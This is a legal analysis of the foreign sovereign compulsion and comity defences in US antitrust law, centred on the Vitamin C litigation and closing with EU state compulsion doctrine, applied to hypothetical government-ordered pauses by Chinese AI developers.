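The Justice Department sued in 1954, alleging among other things that the defendants had conspired to curtail watchmaking in the United States. In 1962 Judge John Cashin held that a collective agreement could be an illegal conspiracy even though Swiss law permitted it. He added that the court could have done nothing if Swiss law had required the defendants' conduct. This remark helped to establish the defence, although it did not help the Swiss firms.

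The industry's later conduct supports the judge's distinction. The watchmakers' federation and the leading maker of movement parts renounced many of their restrictive contracts and altered others so that they no longer applied to American trade. The cartel's other arrangements on production, prices and exclusive dealing changed little. If the firms could stop restraining American trade and remain within the Swiss system, Swiss law had probably not required those restraints. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would probably make a similar argument, that the developer could have obeyed its home government and left American customers out of the agreement.

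### A severe sanction for refusal

In the Venezuelan case, the sanction for disobedience was losing the right to export oil. The threat was credible because in August 1960 the government suspended one of the two producers from selling abroad for breaking its rules. Wright accepted that obedience was, in the words of a scholar he quoted, "a sine qua non of doing business".

A Chinese order backed by the threat of suspending a developer's service would come close to this. The courts have said less about milder penalties, such as losing a subsidy or a place in a state research programme. A plaintiff would argue that a firm can survive without either. The firm might answer that a developer needs access to state computing power as much as an oil producer needs the right to export, but no decision described here goes that far.

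Pressure from other firms does not count as foreign compulsion. Wright noted that a company that joins an illegal boycott because others threatened it remains liable. A developer that joined a pause because its cloud supplier or trade association insisted would therefore have to show that the pressure came from a government order.

The courts have not settled a harder problem about sanctions. Interamerican produced a Venezuelan lawyer's affidavit that the minister had no power to forbid the sales, and that a binding order had to be written and published in the official gazette. Wright refused to consider it, holding that under the act of state doctrine an American court may ask only whether the official and the order existed. The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Mannington Mills, Inc. v. Congoleum Corporation* (1979), stating that a firm has no defence if it could legally have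 refused the foreign government's wishes.

The two positions can be reconciled by asking what would have happened to a firm that refused, since an official who exceeds his authority may still be able to close a business the next day. On that view, a Chinese developer could rely on a regulator's oral instruction if the regulator could in practice punish refusal. A court that applied the Third Circuit's words strictly would ask whether the developer had a legal right to refuse, which would be hard to answer for a developer with nothing in writing.

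### A government acting as a government

Many acts of foreign officials do not carry out government policy. In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), an Oregon lumber company had invested in Honduras to supply the American market. It alleged that the bank and others had conspired to drive it out, using debts owed by an earlier mill owner to obtain a Honduran court order that halted its work. The defendants argued that the order was an act of state. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the Honduran court had only decided a private dispute over security for a debt, not carried out a government policy on the lumber trade.

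*Mannington Mills* applied similar reasoning to patents. A competitor accused Congoleum, an American maker of vinyl flooring, of obtaining patents in 26 countries by fraud. Congoleum replied that only governments can grant patents. The Third Circuit treated the grants as routine administration and found that no government had made Congoleum refuse its competitor a licence. On that reasoning, a Chinese developer could not claim compulsion merely because a regulator had accepted its filing or registered its algorithm.

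The agencies do not recognise an order that a government gives as a trader. They borrow the test from the law of sovereign immunity, which asks whether a government is using powers peculiar to sovereigns or acting as a private party in the market could. A ministry that threatens to revoke a licence is using a sovereign power. A state investment fund that threatens to sell its shares unless a developer slows down is doing what any investor could do, even if its purpose is public safety. A government may be an AI developer's regulator, shareholder and largest customer at once, so the developer needs to know in which capacity the government gave the order.

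### Conduct inside the ordering state

A foreign government can compel conduct on its own territory but not in the United States. The agencies cite *Linseman v. World Hockey Association* (1977) for their territorial rule. The league in that case defended its minimum age for players by pointing to the wishes of the Canadian government, and a federal court in Connecticut refused to let a foreign state's wishes excuse a restraint on the American market.

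The Venezuelan producers met this requirement easily because they only had to keep oil in Venezuela. An order to stop training an AI model in a data centre near Beijing is just as local. American customers might feel the effects, but such effects did not defeat the defence in *Interamerican*.

Orders about release are more complicated, because a developer can supply the same model in several ways. If it serves American users from computers in China, an order to stop resembles an order not to export oil. If it runs the model on rented computers in Virginia, it would have to shut the model down on American soil, and the agencies' rule weighs against the defence. A developer that licenses its model to an American partner would face a further difficulty, because the partner's decision to withdraw the product would be a separate act in the United States. No court has applied the territorial rule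 to a service delivered over the internet, so these conclusions are inferences from cases about goods.

### An order that covers the restraint under attack

The Third Circuit required the foreign decree to be "basic and fundamental" to the alleged violation and more than peripheral to it. Congoleum failed that test too, because the patents may have helped it exclude a rival, but no government had ordered the exclusion.

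This requirement would probably cause AI firms the most trouble. Suppose that a Chinese regulator ordered three developers to stop training models above a certain size for six months. The order would cover only that pause. If the developers agreed to resume on the same day a month after it ended, or to keep their prices level during it, they would have no defence for that agreement. They would also have no defence for agreeing to pause if each firm could have stopped alone, and a plaintiff would ask why they had exchanged training schedules.

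Firms also weaken the defence if they seek the order. In *Interamerican*, Wright stressed that nothing suggested the defendants had procured or induced the ban, and he reasoned that an induced order would bring the case within *Sisal Sales*. The Third Circuit likewise read *Sisal Sales* as a case in which the defendants had arranged the government's involvement. The agencies do not challenge genuine lobbying of foreign governments, so developers might be free to ask Beijing for a compulsory pause but then find it harder to plead compulsion when they obeyed. The decisions discussed here do not resolve this. A firm is safest if it has a record of opposing the order or asking for an exception.

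### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

The Supreme Court had its best chance to rule on the defence in *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986). American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for some twenty years to sell cheaply in the United States while keeping prices high in Japan. Their evidence included Japanese agreements that set minimum export prices and limited how many American distributors each exporter could use. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry told the American courts that it had directed the manufacturers to make these agreements.

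The Court agreed to consider whether firms could be liable for a conspiracy that a foreign government had compelled in part. It held, by five votes to four, that the evidence did not support a conspiracy to charge unreasonably low prices, and it sent the case back without reaching the compulsion issue. It therefore did not decide whether a ministry's direction counts as a command when the firms themselves wrote the agreements, or how to treat partial compulsion. An AI pause could easily involve partial compulsion if a government ordered a halt and the firms settled the details. How much weight a court must give to a ministry's own account remained unsettled until the Court took up the Chinese vitamin C case in 2018.

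*Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) settled a question of comity rather than compulsion. Nineteen states and private plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) of forcing narrower liability cover on the American market. The London firms argued that Parliament had set up a full system of regulation for their market and that their conduct was lawful under it. Justice David Souter, writing for five justices, found no true conflict because the reinsurers did not argue that British law required them to do anything American law prohibited, or that they could not comply with both.

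Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought that the majority had defined conflict too narrowly and that Britain's heavy regulation of the London market made it unreasonable to apply the Sherman Act there. His view would have helped firms whose government supports an arrangement without ordering it. Under the majority's rule, the agencies see no conflict even if foreign law is neutral or the foreign state has a strong policy favouring the conduct. A Chinese law that merely authorised developers to coordinate on safety would leave them free to refrain, so the Sherman Act would still apply in full.

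The agencies consider true conflicts rare, because more countries now have competition laws compatible with US law. A developer would have to show that it had looked for an alternative, for instance by asking the regulator to let it continue serving American customers with an existing model.

### Who has to prove what

Compulsion is a defence, so the defendant must prove it. A plaintiff does not lose at the outset by mentioning a foreign government in its complaint. In *Sabre Shipping v. American President Lines* (1968), a shipping company alleged that its rivals had acted at the Japanese government's direction, and the judge ruled that compulsion was for the defendants to raise. An AI developer would probably have to disclose internal documents before a court ruled on compulsion.

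The Venezuelan producers nevertheless won before trial, and their evidence shows what can be enough. An executive from each company testified that officials had told him the sales must stop. The ministry's weekly bulletin had reported on the case and on the companies' agreement to suspend shipments. An envoy whom Interamerican sent to Caracas confirmed that the minister opposed the sales. Interamerican had also argued in an earlier arbitration that the Venezuelan government had cut off its oil, but now denied that the government had done so.

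The producers' conduct was consistent with their claim that a government ban had stopped them from selling to Interamerican. Venezuela had a surplus of cheap crude, which they had good reason to sell. They had also urged Interamerican to send someone to ask the government to lift the ban, which conspirators would have had little reason to do. Wright held that once the producers had explained their refusal with uncontradicted evidence, Interamerican had to point to facts that called the explanation into doubt.

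The plaintiff could not disprove the order. Its main exhibit was a letter in which the minister appeared to deny giving one, but he declined to authenticate the letter when asked, and its wording was too vague to amount to a denial. In written answers to the court's questions, the minister acknowledged that enforcing the government's price policy could lead companies to change whom they sold to. Wright found it enough that the commission had made its wishes known and that the companies had taken the steps needed to comply, though he observed that the defendants did not claim that "agents stood with guns at the wharves".

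A court today might not accept so little documentary evidence. In Interamerican, Wright had consistent testimony from witnesses on both sides and almost no contrary evidence. A developer's public statements that its participation was voluntary would give the plaintiff such evidence, as would minutes in which rival executives discussed the commercial benefits of a pause.

The agencies prefer a statement from the foreign government itself. They usually accept its formal representation that refusal would have brought severe sanctions, if it explains in detail how the compulsion would work under foreign law. They may discount a statement that is unsupported, ambiguous or inconsistent on its face, and may ask for more if the source of the power to compel is unclear. A useful letter from a Chinese ministry would identify the order, its date and recipients, the legal provision behind it and the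 penalty for disobedience. But security orders may be secret, and a firm may then be unable to produce the document it needs for its defence. A firm would benefit from asking the ministry, when it receives the order, what it may later disclose.

### Whether the defence should exist

Wright reasoned that without the defence, American companies abroad would have to choose one country or the other in which to do business whenever a foreign government gave an order that conflicted with the Sherman Act. A company in that position did not create the conflict and cannot end it, and the threat of triple damages will not persuade the foreign government to change its order, so punishing the company would do little to deter anyone.

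Opponents reply that the firm had a choice, because nobody made it sell in the United States. A company that profits from American customers can weigh the value of that market against the burden of American law, including the risk of damages. This reply is weaker where the order covers production for the whole world. A Chinese developer that stopped training could not protect itself by leaving the American market, at least if former American customers claimed that the halt had deprived them of a better product. The reply is stronger where the firm could have exempted American sales, which is why the courts care so much about whether it could obey both laws.

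The main argument against the defence is that it would let a government raise its exporters' profits at the expense of foreign customers by putting a cartel's terms into a regulation. Abbott (2018), in *The Supreme Court and Animal Science Products*, points out that governments have much less reason to stop cartels whose victims live abroad. He objects to judges setting aside an act of Congress because a foreign government says its own law compelled the conduct. He also wants the United States to seek agreements under which countries would stop defending their exporters' cartels in each other's courts, including by pleading sovereign compulsion.

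Much of Abbott's criticism concerns comity, where judges weigh a list of interests. In *Mannington Mills* the Third Circuit listed ten, including the parties' nationality and the effect on foreign relations, and Abbott notes that the Supreme Court later called such case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable". This objection applies less to the compulsion defence, which depends on whether an order existed and what would have happened to a firm that disobeyed. Courts can answer both questions from evidence.

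Supporters of the compulsion defence can also answer the point about export cartels. A state that wants to protect its firms has to issue a real command, attach a real penalty and take public responsibility for both. This exposes it to trade complaints and retaliation, which are better suited than lawsuits to disputes between governments. The United States has also asked foreign governments to limit exports of steel and cars, and a producer that complied under its own government's order would need the defence in an American court.

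Governments can restrict supply without private firms. Waller's *The Role of Foreign Governments* reproduces the decision in a 1978 lawsuit by an American machinists' union against the OPEC countries, which had agreed among themselves to limit oil production. The Ninth Circuit applied the act of state doctrine and declined to hear the claim because judging those countries' oil policies would have interfered in foreign relations. If the Sherman Act cannot reach governments that limit output themselves, denying the defence to private producers would penalise them because their government regulates the industry instead of owning it. Critics would answer that this gap in the law is a poor reason to create another.

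The defence does not depend on whether the foreign government had a good reason. Venezuela's ministry acted partly out of political dislike for one shareholder, and Wright excused the producers without deciding whether the ministry's concerns were valid. An AI developer under a genuine order would therefore not have to convince an American judge that the pause made anyone safer. But the defence could also protect laboratories whose government ordered them to withhold a model to hurt American buyers.

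## What the Vitamin C case decided about Chinese government direction

The nearest precedent for a Chinese AI developer sued in the United States is the vitamin C litigation, which lasted from January 2005 to October 2022. American buyers accused four Chinese manufacturers of fixing export prices, and the Chinese government told the court that its law had required them to do so. The manufacturers that litigated to the end avoided a judgment of nearly $148 million on grounds of international comity. The appeals court chose not to decide whether China had compelled them.

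### The cartel and the rules behind it

Animal Science Products of Texas and the Ranis Company of New Jersey filed a class action against four Chinese manufacturers, Hebei Welcome, Jiangsu Jiangshan, Northeast Pharmaceutical and Weisheng, in the federal court for the Eastern District of New York. They later added Hebei Welcome's parent, North China Pharmaceutical Group, and the court took over similar suits from California and Massachusetts. By 2002 the four manufacturers supplied more than 80% of American vitamin C imports, according to Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022). The two sides broadly agreed that the price-fixing had happened but disagreed about whether Chinese law had required it.

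According to the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), the Chinese ministry now called the Ministry of Commerce took control of vitamin C exports after a price war that began in 1996. It worked through the China Chamber of Commerce of Medicines and Health Products Importers and Exporters, which the government had created and supervised. Exporters sat on the Chamber's Vitamin C Sub-Committee, which met to agree prices, and the four manufacturers made up the Sub-Committee's executive council.

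China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the Ministry replaced its 1997 rules a few months later. The buyers claimed only for the period after the old system began to change, so much of the case concerned how far the government still compelled the sellers' conduct after the reform.

| | Rules from 1997 | Rules from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could export | Only members of the Sub-Committee | Members and non-members |
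| Prices | Members had to apply the coordinated price strictly | Chambers reported "industry-wide negotiated prices" to Customs and checked contracts against them |
| Quantities | Ministry set production quotas | No quota in the new notice |
| Leaving the Sub-Committee | Only with its council's approval | Members could resign freely |
| Penalty for undercutting | Smaller export quota or loss of the right to export | No stamp on the contract; criticism, warning or loss of membership |

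The 2002 procedure was called "price verification and chop", a chop being an official seal. An exporter sent its contract to the Chamber, which compared the contract price with the industry's agreed price and stamped the contract if the price conformed. The exporter then showed the stamp to Customs. During the period in dispute, a contract had to set a price of at least $3.35 a kilogram to be stamped.

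The manufacturers usually sold for far more than the $3.35 minimum. In June 2003 six Chinese producers met with the Chamber and agreed on a floor of $9.20, though within weeks all six were quoting lower prices. The four leading producers also agreed to limit production in the first half of 2004. The Chamber's stamp did not depend on either agreement, so even if the government had compelled the $3.35 minimum, the manufacturers still had to explain why they had agreed to a higher price and to production limits.

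### The Ministry's account and the evidence against it

In June 2006 the Ministry filed a brief supporting the manufacturers, the first official appearance by the Chinese government in an American court. It argued that the Chamber, unlike an ordinary trade association, carried out a pricing system that the state had imposed to keep exports stable and profitable. The government had insisted that the industry coordinate to set prices, though it had not chosen them itself. The Ministry warned that Americans would misread expressions such as "voluntary self-restraint", which described something firms had to do. It repeated this position in two submissions in 2008 and one in 2009.

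The buyers answered with the industry's own records. In November 2001 the Sub-Committee had agreed to fix the export price at $3 a kilogram and limit supply. The Chamber announced on its website that the companies had done so by their own decisions and "without any government intervention". In 2002 China told the WTO that it had given up "export administration" of vitamin C as of January. In 2003 the Chamber circulated its list of agreed prices for key exports but left the space for vitamin C blank.

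Qiao Haili, the Sub-Committee's secretary general, gave evidence that helped both sides. In a 2003 memorandum to the Ministry, he complained that the chambers' rules lacked a legal basis and that only "honest fellows" would follow them. He later admitted that nobody had ever punished a company for charging less than $3.35. But he also swore in an affidavit that in practice no manufacturer could abandon the Sub-Committee. The memorandum deserves more weight than the affidavit because Qiao wrote it before anyone had sued. He also asked in it for government help in asserting the chambers' authority, however, so he may have been describing a real rule that he could not yet enforce.

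Other evidence suggested that the manufacturers did not take the system very seriously. Animal Science Products told the Supreme Court that virtually all shipments to the United States went out without a stamp, and that the Sub-Committee stopped meeting after the lawsuit began. An employee of one manufacturer wrote in 2005 that the government would take most of the responsibility if the companies lost, and that they needed to act in "a more hidden and smart way". These points come from the buyers' own brief, but it cites the trial record.

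The Ministry damaged its credibility by attaching the Sub-Committee's repealed 1997 charter to its first brief and, according to the buyers, not disclosing that a 2002 charter existed. It described the duty to apply the coordinated price strictly as most significant, but the new charter had dropped that duty. In its 2009 statement, the Ministry called the WTO declaration irrelevant because China had made it in a different context. The US Trade Representative gave the manufacturers some independent support, reporting to Congress in December 2003 that China still maintained price controls on several products and services, and reaching the same conclusion in 2004 and 2006.

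### The verdict and the arithmetic of the judgment

The trial judges did not accept the Ministry's account. Judge David Trager refused to dismiss the case in 2008, and Judge Brian Cogan refused to end it before trial in 2011. Cogan thought the Ministry's statements read like "a carefully crafted and phrased litigation position". He rejected foreign sovereign compulsion because the manufacturers had acted voluntarily and had not shown that they risked severe sanctions. He added that even if Chinese law had compelled some of their conduct, it had not compelled all of it.

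Three of the four manufacturers settled. Jiangshan paid $10.5 million before the trial. Just before the jury began to deliberate, Weisheng paid $22.5 million and Northeast paid $500,000. On 14 March 2013 the jury found Hebei Welcome and its parent liable for $54.1 million. It separately found that they had not proved that the Chinese government "actually compelled" their conduct.

The court tripled the $54.1 million in damages to $162.3 million and subtracted the $33.5 million in settlements, leaving $128.8 million. It then added the buyers' legal fees and entered judgment for $147,831,471.03. The appeals court does not itemise the fees, which by this arithmetic were about $19 million. Under American law, each member of a cartel is liable for the whole loss, including loss caused by its partners' sales, so the last defendants owed far more than any of those that had settled. The court also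 permanently barred the last defendants from further anticompetitive conduct.

### How much weight a foreign government's statement carries

The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the judgment in September 2016. It reasoned in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016) that the manufacturers could not have obeyed both countries' laws and that the trial court should have declined the case on grounds of comity. The judges acknowledged that the 2002 notice did not expressly order price-fixing, but they relied on the Ministry's interpretation and held that an American court is "bound to defer" to a foreign government that appears before it and gives a reasonable account of its own law. The Ministry's appearance decided the case, since the judges added in a footnote that Cogan's handling of the evidence would have been "entirely appropriate" if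 China had stayed away.

The Supreme Court agreed to review only this rule of deference. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), a lawyer for the Ministry appeared in support of the manufacturers and one for the United States appeared in support of the buyers. On 14 June 2018 the Court ruled unanimously against the Second Circuit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a federal court should give a foreign government's account of its law "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive.

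The ruling rests on Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge determining foreign law consider any relevant material or source, whether or not a party submitted it. A judge who had to stop at an official statement could not do that. The Court drew a comparison with state attorneys general, whose views on their own states' laws receive respect from federal courts but do not control the result. It listed the considerations that determine how much weight a statement deserves, which Constitutional Law Reporter's *Courts Must Give “Respectful Consideration” to Foreign Governments’ Interpretations of Own Laws* (2018) reproduces:

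1. its clarity, thoroughness and support
2. its context and purpose
3. the transparency of the foreign legal system
4. the role and authority of the official or body that made it
5. its consistency with the government's past positions

The Court advised caution about statements that foreign governments make during litigation. *Respectful Consideration*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a foreign government may tell an American court something false or inconsistent without expecting much trouble at home. It also cites the opposing view that governments often return to American courts and have a reputation to protect, and mentions a remote possibility that a submission could bind a state under international law.

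The justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the cartel. They called the material the trial judge had relied on, including the WTO statement and the charters, "at least relevant" and returned the case for reconsideration (Howe 2018, *Opinion analysis*).

### The 2021 decision

On 10 August 2021 the Second Circuit reached the same result for different reasons. Judge William Nardini wrote the majority opinion, which Judge José Cabranes joined. Judge Richard Wesley, who had joined the unanimous 2016 decision, dissented.

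Nardini began by separating true conflict from foreign sovereign compulsion, which Cogan had treated as much the same thing. He held that under *Hartford Fire* a court decides whether there is a true conflict by looking at what the foreign law requires on its face, without weighing the penalties for disobedience. In his view, comity requires respect for another state's laws regardless of how harshly that state punishes offenders. A true conflict can also exist where the state leaves firms some discretion in how they carry out their duty, whereas the compulsion defence protects only what the state actually forced them to do. The distinction made the defendants' task much easier, because weak enforcement had been one of their main problems at trial.

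Nardini concluded from the Chinese rules that the manufacturers had to negotiate prices with each other. The Chamber had to report "industry-wide negotiated prices" to Customs and the Ministry, and it had given the Sub-Committee the job of coordinating vitamin C exports. The stamp applied only to the $3.35 minimum, but he read the duty to coordinate as covering actual market prices too. He considered it irrelevant that the manufacturers sometimes failed to agree, or agreed and then cheated, because the duty existed whether or not they performed it well.

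The right to resign from the Sub-Committee was harder to explain. Nardini accepted the Ministry's position that the duty to coordinate did not depend on membership. He reasoned that an industry-wide negotiation could hardly take place without the country's only vitamin C manufacturers, so resigning would not have released them from that duty. But his own account of the facts weakens this point. It mentions smaller manufacturers joining the Sub-Committee in 2002 and six domestic manufacturers at the June 2003 meeting, so the four were not the whole industry by then.

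The two sides of the court applied the Supreme Court's considerations to the same submissions and came to opposite conclusions.

| Consideration | Majority | Judge Wesley |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and support | Coherent and based on the regulations, though the first brief blurred the old rules with the new | Confused the 1997 and 2002 systems and ignored the rights to resign and to suspend price review |
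| Context and purpose | Reason for caution, since the Ministry shared an interest with the defendants; its unprecedented appearance still counted for something | Strongly against: the Ministry took this position only once there was a lawsuit |
| Transparency | Inconclusive: an opaque system makes official help more useful and harder to check | Not discussed |
| Role and authority | Considerable weight, as the highest authority on Chinese exports | Not discussed |
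| Past positions | China may have loosened control without abandoning it, and may have exaggerated its reforms to the WTO | Conflicted with what China told the WTO |

The majority was generous to China about the WTO statement. Nardini thought it entirely plausible that China had overstated its reforms to satisfy the WTO, and recognised that it might now be overstating its control to save its exporters. He concluded that any contradiction weakened only the claim of coercion, not the claim that a legal duty existed. This reasoning depends on his distinction between the two doctrines, because the same contradiction could have been very damaging to a compulsion defence.

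### The comity balance

Because a true conflict did not decide the case by itself, Nardini also weighed a condensed version of the ten *Mannington Mills* factors, and found that several favoured dismissal. The defendants were Chinese companies and had reached their agreements in China. The Chinese government had followed the case closely for years and regarded it as a threat to its right to regulate its own firms, so enforcing a large judgment would irritate it further. The State Department's opinion would have carried considerable weight, but the department had not given one.

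Nardini gave heavy weight to reciprocity. He reasoned that if American companies fixed prices because US law required it and were then sued in China, the US government would expect the Chinese court to accept that requirement as a defence and would take a refusal as an affront. The comparison was hypothetical, because the parties had not identified any American rule that required exporters to fix prices.

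The foreseeable harm to American customers probably weighed against dismissal. The Chamber had aimed to make the industry profitable and had assumed that domestic antitrust laws generally did not reach foreign trade. Nardini treated the likely effectiveness of a judgment and the availability of other remedies as roughly neutral. Chinese courts may refuse to enforce foreign judgments that offend China's sovereignty or public interest, but the United States could still complain to the WTO or negotiate.

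Nardini interpreted the Sherman Act as not reaching the defendants' conduct in these circumstances, and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case for good. The defendants had argued that the court had power over the case but should decline to use it, which is the more familiar form of comity. He instead used comity to determine what Congress had meant the Act to cover.

The majority addressed compulsion in a footnote, saying it "might be inclined to the view" that China had compelled at least part of the conduct with enough force for the defence. It did not decide the point because it had already disposed of the case on comity. To decide it, the judges would have had to predict what would have happened to a manufacturer that refused. They would also have had to consider whether the defendants had acted in bad faith by never asking Chinese officials to bring the export rules into line with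 American law. As a result, no appellate court ruled on the jury's finding that the defendants had not proved compulsion.

### Wesley's reading of the same documents

Judge Wesley would have upheld the judgment. He thought the manufacturers could have obeyed both countries' laws by resigning from the Sub-Committee and setting their own prices at or above the minimum. In its 2003 announcement, the government promised non-members the same treatment as members, and the Ministry had accepted that exporters no longer needed to belong. Wesley observed that landlords in an American city with rent control do not conspire merely because they all obey the same limit. Exporters that each respected a price floor would likewise have made no agreement.

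His second point was that China had required at most a minimum price. Wang Qi, a Jiangshan executive, testified that his company was free to decide its prices above $3.35 and that nobody outside it had ordered it to charge more. The Chamber had written that it limited "the floor prices but not the ceiling prices". The majority relied on another part of Wang's testimony, that his company had talked to its rivals throughout the period about raising prices. That testimony shows that the manufacturers coordinated, which they hardly denied, but it is much weaker evidence that the law made them do it.

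Wesley also objected to the majority's view that any conflict was enough. Even if Chinese law required the manufacturers to agree on a minimum price to avoid anti-dumping cases abroad, he saw no reason why comity should protect agreements on much higher prices. He would at least have sent the case back for the trial court to limit damages to sales above the minimum. The buyers' expert had calculated their losses assuming that China would have enforced a minimum of $3.35.

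For prices above the minimum, Wesley has the stronger argument if the test is compulsion, since the majority conceded that the stamp procedure enforced only the minimum. The majority's position is stronger under a face-value test, because the Ministry had built its procedure around prices that the industry had to negotiate. In a brief to the Supreme Court before the 2018 ruling, the US Solicitor General suggested that the manufacturers' argument might fit better under compulsion than comity. He also criticised the 2016 decision for giving too little weight to the American victims and too much to China's objections.

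### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

In September 2021 the buyers asked the Second Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court, as PYMNTS's *2nd Circuit Asked to Revive Chinese Vitamin C Antitrust Case* reported. The court refused on 21 October. The buyers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case a second time.

The purchasers argued that the Supreme Court had already interpreted the Sherman Act with comity in mind and did not allow judges to redraw its limits case by case. They said the decision conflicted with those of at least five other appeals courts. They also objected to reading Chinese law at face value. The manufacturers' own expert, Professor Shen Sibao, had explained that Chinese officials often apply general rules through "oral directions, even including telephone calls". If that is right, a court that focuses on published texts may miss both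 unwritten commands and written duties that officials never meant to enforce.

The Supreme Court declined the petition in *Animal Science Products, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* (2022) on 3 October 2022. A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below, so the 2021 ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Second Circuit's three states. Vinson & Elkins argued in *Had Enough Vitamin C?* that the ruling strengthens the comity defence, and within those states it clearly does.

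### Magnesite and bauxite

American buyers brought similar cases over two Chinese minerals, and neither produced an appellate ruling on compulsion. Animal Science Products also sued exporters of magnesite, used in furnace linings and animal feed, in federal court in New Jersey. The trial court dismissed the claim in 2010 because it believed it lacked jurisdiction under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act, the 1982 statute that defines when the Sherman Act reaches foreign commerce. In 2011 the Third Circuit revived the case, holding that the statute sets out part of what a plaintiff must prove and does not limit the court's power to hear the claim. The Second Circuit later observed that the Third Circuit had not needed to address the issues in the vitamin C appeal.

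In the bauxite case, *Resco Products v. Bosai Minerals*, the buyer accused Chinese exporters of restricting supply and raising the price of an ore used in heat-resistant bricks. In 2010 a federal judge in Pennsylvania put the case on hold because the US government was challenging China's export restrictions on bauxite and other raw materials at the WTO. To win there, the US government had to show that China was restricting exports. This worked against the buyer, because the more of the shortage the US government traced to the Chinese state, the easier it became for the exporters to blame their government. The WTO's judges ruled against China's export quotas in 2011 and 2012.

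The course of the three cases depended heavily on where the plaintiffs filed. The New Jersey appeal concerned the reach of American law, the Pennsylvania judge waited for a trade tribunal to rule, and the New York courts spent sixteen years considering what Chinese officials had required.

### What a Chinese AI developer could take from the result

If a Chinese regulator published a rule requiring the leading developers to meet, agree on a limit for training runs and report it, and American customers sued them in New York, the 2021 decision would help the developers a great deal. They would not have to prove that refusing would have ruined them, and it would matter little that they had chosen the limit themselves or sometimes exceeded it. If the rule required an agreement that the Sherman Act forbids, there would be a true conflict between Chinese and American law, and the remaining comity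 factors would probably favour Chinese firms that had acted in China.

No Chinese AI rule described so far requires competitors to agree with one another. The generative AI measures bind each provider separately, as a price floor does on Wesley's reading, and the industry commitments of December 2024, as written, are only encouragement. The Vitamin C majority accepted that "self-discipline" could describe an obligation because a ministerial notice required the industry to produce negotiated prices. A developer that signed an industry code would need to point to a comparable instrument, and a telephone call from an official would be a weak substitute if the court started with the text of the law.

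The developers could ask their ministry for a statement, but they could no longer expect it to settle the matter. A plaintiff would look for what Chinese officials had told other audiences. If Beijing had called the arrangement voluntary at a summit, or had publicly opposed a slowdown, that would be equivalent to China's WTO declaration in the Vitamin C case. The Ministry of Commerce's statement in that case carried considerable weight because the ministry was the top authority on exports. A statement from an industry alliance, or from a ministry without power over the subject, would carry less.

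If a pacing agreement included American developers, some defendants would be American and part of the conduct would take place in the United States, so nationality and location would no longer clearly favour dismissal, as they did in the vitamin C case. The State Department might also give its opinion on such an important agreement, and a court would probably take that opinion seriously. If the Justice Department sued, the developers would also lose a point that helped the vitamin C manufacturers, because the majority noted that the department had not prosecuted those companies.

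The case gives a developer little to cite for the compulsion defence itself. The trial judge and the jury rejected it, and the only support on appeal is a tentative footnote that also mentions the defendants' failure to ask their government for relief.

The eventual victory did not help every defendant. Jiangshan, Weisheng and Northeast had paid $33.5 million by the time the jury began to deliberate in 2013, eight years before the ruling that the Sherman Act did not reach the conduct.

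## Pleading government compulsion under European Union competition law

A developer that escapes liability in New York can still face enforcement of Article 101 by the European Commission or the member states' competition authorities. If the state compulsion defence succeeds, Article 101 does not apply and there is no infringement. If officials only requested, approved or arranged the conduct, the firm is liable, and the officials' role can at most lower its fine.

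### What a member state's law must do

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, stated the modern rule in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997). Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, had complained to the Commission about the French racing companies and the Pari Mutuel Urbain, the body through which they took off-course bets, a business French law reserved to them. The Court held that the Treaty's competition rules cover only what firms do on their own initiative. A firm falls outside the rules if national legislation requires its anticompetitive conduct, or creates a framework that by itself eliminates any possibility of competition. If the law leaves room for "autonomous conduct", the rules apply to that conduct.

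The Court also held that a firm's liability does not depend on whether the national law is compatible with the Treaty. A company can therefore use the defence even if the law it obeyed breaches the Treaty.

EU judges have read the rule narrowly, and the defence rarely succeeds. Its best-known success came in the sugar cartel case, *Suiker Unie* (1975), in which the Commission had accused producers of controlling deliveries of sugar to Italy. The Court annulled that part of the decision because Italian regulation had already removed most of the competition the producers were accused of restricting. It upheld much of the rest because the producers had kept some freedom in other markets and had used it to restrict competition further.

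A private agreement remains subject to Article 101 even after a government approves it. In *BNIC v Clair* (1985), the French cognac trade's joint body agreed minimum prices for spirits, and a minister then extended the agreement by order to the whole trade. A dealer who had paid growers less than the minimum challenged the agreement. The Court held that Article 101 still applied because the members had negotiated the prices before the minister acted. If AI developers agreed a release timetable and a minister then made it compulsory, a competition authority could still challenge their agreement.

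A regulator's supervision fails as a defence for a similar reason. Germany's telecoms regulator had approved charges by Deutsche Telekom, the former state monopoly, that left rivals too little margin to compete. The company argued that it had done only what the regulator allowed. In 2010 the Court of Justice upheld the company's liability because it could have adjusted its retail prices within the regulator's limits. The case concerned abuse of a dominant position under Article 102, but the Court applies the same test of autonomy under Article 101.

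### Laws that require and laws that encourage

The Court of Justice had its clearest opportunity to distinguish state command from encouragement in a case about the Italian match industry. Legislation from 1923 had grouped the country's match manufacturers in a consortium, the Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi (CIF), which divided production among its members while a ministry set retail prices. After a German manufacturer complained that it was struggling to sell in Italy, the Italian competition authority took action against CIF. CIF went to court, and the Italian judges asked the Court of Justice what a competition authority should do when national law supports a cartel.

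The Court answered in 2003 that a competition authority must refuse to apply national legislation that requires or facilitates conduct contrary to Article 101. The consequences for the firms depend on what the legislation did and when:

1. If the law required the conduct, the authority may not penalise the firms for what they did before it set the law aside. Legal certainty protects a company that obeyed a binding rule.
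2. Once the authority's decision is final, the firms can no longer rely on the law, and the authority can penalise them if they continue.
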